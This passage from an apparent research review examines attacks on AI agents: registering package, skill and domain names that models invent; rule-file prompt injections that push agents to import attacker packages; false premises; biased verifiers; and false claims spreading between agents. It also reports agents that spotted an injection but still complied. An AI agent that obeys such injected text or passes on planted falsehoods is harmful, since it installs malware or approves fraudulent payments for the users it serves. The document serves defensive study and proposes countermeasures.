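Spira and colleagues reported the attack to the companies involved, and most of those that replied between February and May 2026 said the problem lay elsewhere. GitHub said that users are meant to be able to create repositories under available names, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic's security reporting programme excludes hallucinations, and the company added that other companies made the assistants involved. OpenAI and xAI also said that reports about model output were out of scope, though xAI's safety team later accepted the report for evaluation.

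Cursor classed the attack as a prompt injection that its programme excludes and compared it to a user asking the agent to clone an untrusted repository. OpenClaw argued that an operator who installs a skill has decided to trust it. Google filed a bug with its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails.

Many of these replies concern what a company pays researchers for, and a rejected report can still lead to a fix. But the arguments from Cursor and OpenClaw are weak, because the user asked for a genuine project or skill and never decided to trust the stranger whose version the agent substituted. NanoClaw had a better argument. Its agents run in an isolated container, so an attack can't reach the rest of the computer, though NanoClaw accepts that an attacker could take any data inside the container.

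The maker of the agent can best prevent the error, because its software handles both the user's request and the address the agent is about to fetch. Platforms can help by controlling names. Spira and colleagues propose that GitHub could forbid different owners from using the same project name, but this would disrupt ordinary collaboration, because contributors usually keep a project's name when they copy it into their own account. Reserving the names that models are most likely to invent would be less disruptive. The 18 addresses that more than one model invented for the ten recent projects would be a manageable start, though new projects become popular every day.

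ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a risk but said that registering one is not enough for an attack, because its automated reviews and scans block malicious skills before users can download them. Spira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this claim, since for ethical reasons they published only harmless copies on ClawHub. They cite research showing that simple techniques can get past such scanners, and a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

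That is good evidence that screening can fail, but it doesn't show how often. The success rates of 40% to 100% therefore apply only to malicious skills that have already passed the checks, and the real rate would be lower, depending on how many such skills ClawHub blocks. ClawHub also said it was considering reserving high-risk names and making agents verify a skill before installing it. Both measures would work even against malicious skills that its scanners miss.

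### Invented web domains

Models invent web addresses too. For *Phantom Squatting* (2026), Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small commercial models and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and threat databases already listed 0.61% as malicious. The team designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, so these are not the rates ordinary users would see.

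Unit 42 reports that the invented addresses included about 250,000 unregistered domains, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of its data. By its own breakdown, only about 87,630 of the nonexistent addresses had an unregistered main domain, too few to contain 250,000 different ones. The others were invented pages or subdomains of domains that already had an owner.

The team put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and checked for new registrations. It describes two cases in detail, both involving imitations of national postal services:

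- The models produced the first domain on 8 March 2026. An attacker registered it 23 days later for a fake version of the postal service's online marketplace, which stole card details and identity data.
- The second domain came up on 18 February. An attacker registered it 51 days later and used it to offer a malicious Android app.

The targets in both cases were human customers of the postal services. Unit 42 considers agents the more dangerous target, because an agent could fetch an invented address and act on the contents without anyone checking. It reports no case of this happening.

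It also doesn't show that a model sent any victim to these sites, or that the attackers got the names from a model. The first attacker used an AI coding assistant to copy the real shop and build the fake one, but the recovered logs don't show the assistant choosing the domain. Phishers have long combined a brand name with a plausible word, and models may simply do the same.

One of Unit 42's shorter examples supports this simpler explanation. An attacker had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the team's models produced it. Unit 42 takes this to confirm that models and attackers come up with the same names. If so, attackers would register some domains on a long watchlist even if none of them ever consulted a model. Showing that models play a part would require comparing the watchlist with similar names that no model had produced, much as Churilov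 did with published and unpublished package names. The watchlist can still give defenders a few weeks' warning, wherever attackers get their names.

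## False information that attackers induce, and how it spreads between agents

An attacker who registers an invented name has to wait for a model to make the mistake by itself. Attackers can instead induce a mistake by giving the model misleading material. The simplest kind is a false premise, where a question or document treats something nonexistent as real and leaves the model to fill in the details.

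### False premises

Raj and Sahu tried this with software packages, using 300 handwritten prompts and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the bait prompts named packages that don't exist, and others used wording that invited the model to make one up. The share of prompts on which the model still failed after a retry ranged from 0% to 10% for routine tasks and from 40% to 73% for bait. Of all 300 prompts, 38% needed a retry and 28.7% still failed after it.

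These figures overstate how often the model invented something. About half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and the detector flagged them only because their registry records looked suspicious. The most frequent, pil, accounts for 36 of 179 flags, although correct code imports the real image package Pillow under that name. Each group also had only 5 to 30 prompts. The gap between routine and bait prompts is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

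Asking for a nonexistent package by name rarely made the model propose it. In ten such prompts, the model proposed the exact name once, proposed a similar name three times, and used real packages in the other six. An attacker who wants a model to install one particular package would need a more reliable method.

Models accepted false premises more readily in medical tests. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put fabricated details into clinical cases and collected 5,400 answers, 300 from each of six models under each of three conditions. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of answers repeated or elaborated on the false detail. A prompt warning the models about this cut the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words,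 made no difference.

The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted the false detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o, but a single warning prompt reduced this to 7.67%. Every case contained a fabrication, so the test can't show how often a warned model would reject a detail that is unusual but true.

Dangerous hallucinations can be much rarer than hallucinations overall. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Untraceable references were by far the most common error. Allaf and Ozcan drew the line between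 harmless and dangerous errors themselves, so another panel might get a different figure.

These medical tests measured only text. Agents can also act on false details, so the important measure for them is the share of these that end up in a tool call. An invented reference in a summary may do little damage, but a payment sent to an invented account number could be expensive.

### Altered rule files

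Coding agents read rule files, which contain a project's instructions on matters such as style, tools and testing. Developers often download rule files shared by strangers. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added text to such files to make agents replace a well-known package with one the attacker controls.

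The main experiment used five open-weight models in an agent program called OpenHands, with manual confirmations switched off. The replacement packages were harmless and came from a local registry. On average, the agents imported the attacker's package in 79% of tasks. The package ran in 68% of the tasks where the agent's code normally ran without errors.

The researchers had prepared the text on the same agent they then attacked, which gave the attacker an advantage here. When they reused text prepared on OpenHands against other agents, Cursor imported the package in 69% to 98% of tasks, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 31% to 59%. The rate fell to 18.6% for changes to large existing projects, which were tested on only 43 tasks.

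Wang and colleagues also read Claude Code's records for 87 tasks that involved the package NumPy. The attack succeeded in 27. In 33 others, the agent tried to import the attacker's package, but it was not installed, so the import failed and the agent went back to NumPy. The agent refused in 16 cases because it suspected an attack, and ignored the added text in 11. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent identified the text as an injection in its reasoning but still complied.

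This attack is prompt injection, not hallucination, despite the title. The attacker chose a real package, and the model uses it because of an instruction in a file. The more capable models were more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models following instructions more faithfully. Training a model to invent fewer names would not help, nor would checking that the package exists. A list of approved packages would help, as would reviewing every rule file before an agent reads it.

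Filters for hidden instructions can't catch a false premise, and they also struggle with rule files, which consist of instructions. On 100 clean and 100 altered rule files, five detectors missed between 20% and 100% of the altered ones. The detector that missed 20% also flagged 34% of the clean files.

Some attacks combine injected instructions with false evidence. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations, and one of the two methods used fake meta-analyses and guidelines. Removing the instruction from such an attack could leave the false evidence in place.

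### Documentation that may target agents

The clearest case outside the laboratory is PromptMink, a malware campaign described in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026). ReversingLabs attributes it to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The campaign involved neither an invented name nor a hidden instruction. It comprised 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months, mostly on npm.

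The attackers split the packages into two layers. Packages in the first layer offer cryptocurrency functions and contain no malware, but they depend on packages in the second layer, which steal passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and made the first-layer package depend on it. Anyone who read only the first-layer package's own code would have missed the malware.

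Pezo suspects that the real targets were coding agents, because there were so many packages and their documentation praised them so heavily. He found two uses that involved agents. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that one of the packages had a function it needed. In February, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to a crypto trading agent.

This is good evidence that agents helped spread real malware, but weaker evidence that the documentation persuaded them, because a co-authored commit doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the package. The attackers' intention is also Pezo's inference. The campaign continued after his report. Panther, another security company, counted nine new packages in the first eight days of May 2026.

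### How one falsehood spreads

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "cascading hallucination" for false information that an agent produces and that its memory, tools or other agents then reinforce. Within a single task, an agent may review its own work and treat an earlier mistake as fact. If it saves the mistake to memory, later sessions start from it. A false value can also enter a tool call, as in an OWASP scenario where an agent sends data to an interface that doesn't exist. The agent can also pass the mistake on to other agents, which may have no access to the original source.

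OWASP's scenarios are hypothetical, but Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how false information spreads between agents. They planted one false statement in the instructions of the first agent in each of six widely used multi-agent frameworks, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, even in setups that included a reviewer or quality tester.

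How far a false statement spread depended heavily on which agent it was planted in. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, a false statement planted in the central agent reached every agent. One planted in a worker agent reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

Agents tend to obey their instructions, so a false statement planted in them is unusually persuasive. In a separate test, the researchers sent the statement as an ordinary message. On its own, it mostly failed, although it succeeded in 47% of runs in one combination of framework and task. When they presented it as urgent or as coming from a credible source, it succeeded in 32% to 100% of runs.

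Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. In each round, an agent that holds the false claim passes it to a given reader with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. If k of an agent's sources hold the claim, the chance that the agent adopts it in that round is

P(adopt) = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For groups in which all agents read each other's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With this β, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one colleague and 75% of the time after hearing it from three (1 − 0.63³). The formula treats the three colleagues as independent sources, and the agent apparently does much the same, even if all three got the claim from one place.

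In a group of n such agents, a claim that few agents hold at first will spread if β × (n − 1) is greater than δ. With six agents and the fitted δ of 0.025, a defence that only made agents more sceptical would have to bring β below 0.5% (0.025 ÷ 5) to prevent this. A modest filter would slow the spread but not stop it, so the system also needs a way to correct agents that already hold the claim.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each agent revising the earlier answers. Across 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where 0 is best, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

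But the average scores for each model match the scores for each position to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The main experiment therefore can't show whether scores improved because later agents corrected earlier ones or because the later models scored better on this measure. It also had no attacker, so even a real improvement would be weak evidence of how agents would handle a false claim designed to survive correction.

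### From a missing order number to a payment

A false claim can become an approved action. Suppose a company uses three agents to handle invoices. The first reads each invoice and fills in a form, the second checks the form, and the third prepares the payment for a manager to approve.

1. An attacker sends an invoice for work that nobody ordered and leaves out the order number.
2. The form requires an order number, so the first agent invents a plausible one.
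3. The second agent sees a complete form with a number in the right format and marks the invoice as matched to an order.
4. The third agent prepares the payment and writes that the order has passed verification.
5. The manager sees a routine payment that two agents seem to have checked, and approves it.
6. The system saves the sender as a known supplier, which makes the next false invoice look safer.

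The invoice contained no hidden instruction, and each agent did roughly what its role required. The failure came from treating the second agent's approval as new evidence, even though it had seen only what the first agent wrote. Looking up the order number in the company's purchasing records at step 3 would have stopped the payment.

### What stops a cascade

Cross-checking works only if the attacker can't change the source used for the check, which is true of the purchasing records but not of a public package registry. Checking several sources isn't necessarily better than checking one, because they may all have copied the same mistake, as happened with react-codeshift.

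The best-tested defence against cascades, from Xie and colleagues, is a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and sends contradictory ones back to the sender with the evidence against them. Depending on how strict the setting is, it either passes uncertain claims on with a warning label or checks them against outside evidence. A middle setting runs this check only on uncertain claims from the most influential agents, which saves money and fits the finding that falsehoods spread best from the centre of the network.

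Verifying claims against outside evidence and sending false ones back kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs in every setting. Detection alone was not reliable. Early correction also helped. In one setup, intervening at the second message left an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds when intervening at the sixth. These results come from laboratory tasks in which the attackers did not adapt to the defence. A determined attacker would probably look for claims that the outside evidence doesn't cover.

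Confidence thresholds are less promising. A common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, assuming that invented answers vary more than true ones. But models tend to repeat the package names they invent, so a threshold based on agreement would accept the repeated names, which are also the most useful to an attacker.

A second agent can check the first one's work, but it may make the same mistakes. When Llama 3.1 8B failed on 85 prompts in Raj and Sahu's test, a larger model from the same family took over and failed on 71 of them. This is only indirect evidence, since the larger model wrote new answers instead of checking the old ones. The prompts were also the hardest in the set, and the detector's false alarms would have counted against both models.

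Raj and Sahu recommend using a model from another family as the checker, but they didn't test this. It would probably help, although Churilov found that models from different companies invent some of the same package names. Attackers can also target the checker. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes an attack that biases the verification step towards accepting false claims, which then seem more credible because they were checked. A checker is therefore most useful when it has access to evidence that the first agent didn't supply.

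The same applies to human approval. A manager who sees only the agents' conclusion can do little but trust it. Showing the invoice next to an empty search result for the order number gives the manager a reason to refuse. OWASP warns that attackers can also wear reviewers down with many requests, and suggests automating low-risk decisions so that people have time for the risky ones. But in the invoice example, the agents' own mistake made the payment look low-risk, so the rule for when to ask a human should depend on facts the agents can't alter, such as the payment amount or whether the company has paid that account before.

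It is still unclear how much human approval would help. Wang and colleagues turned off confirmations, so their success rates apply to agents that run unattended and don't measure how many attacks a reviewer would have caught.
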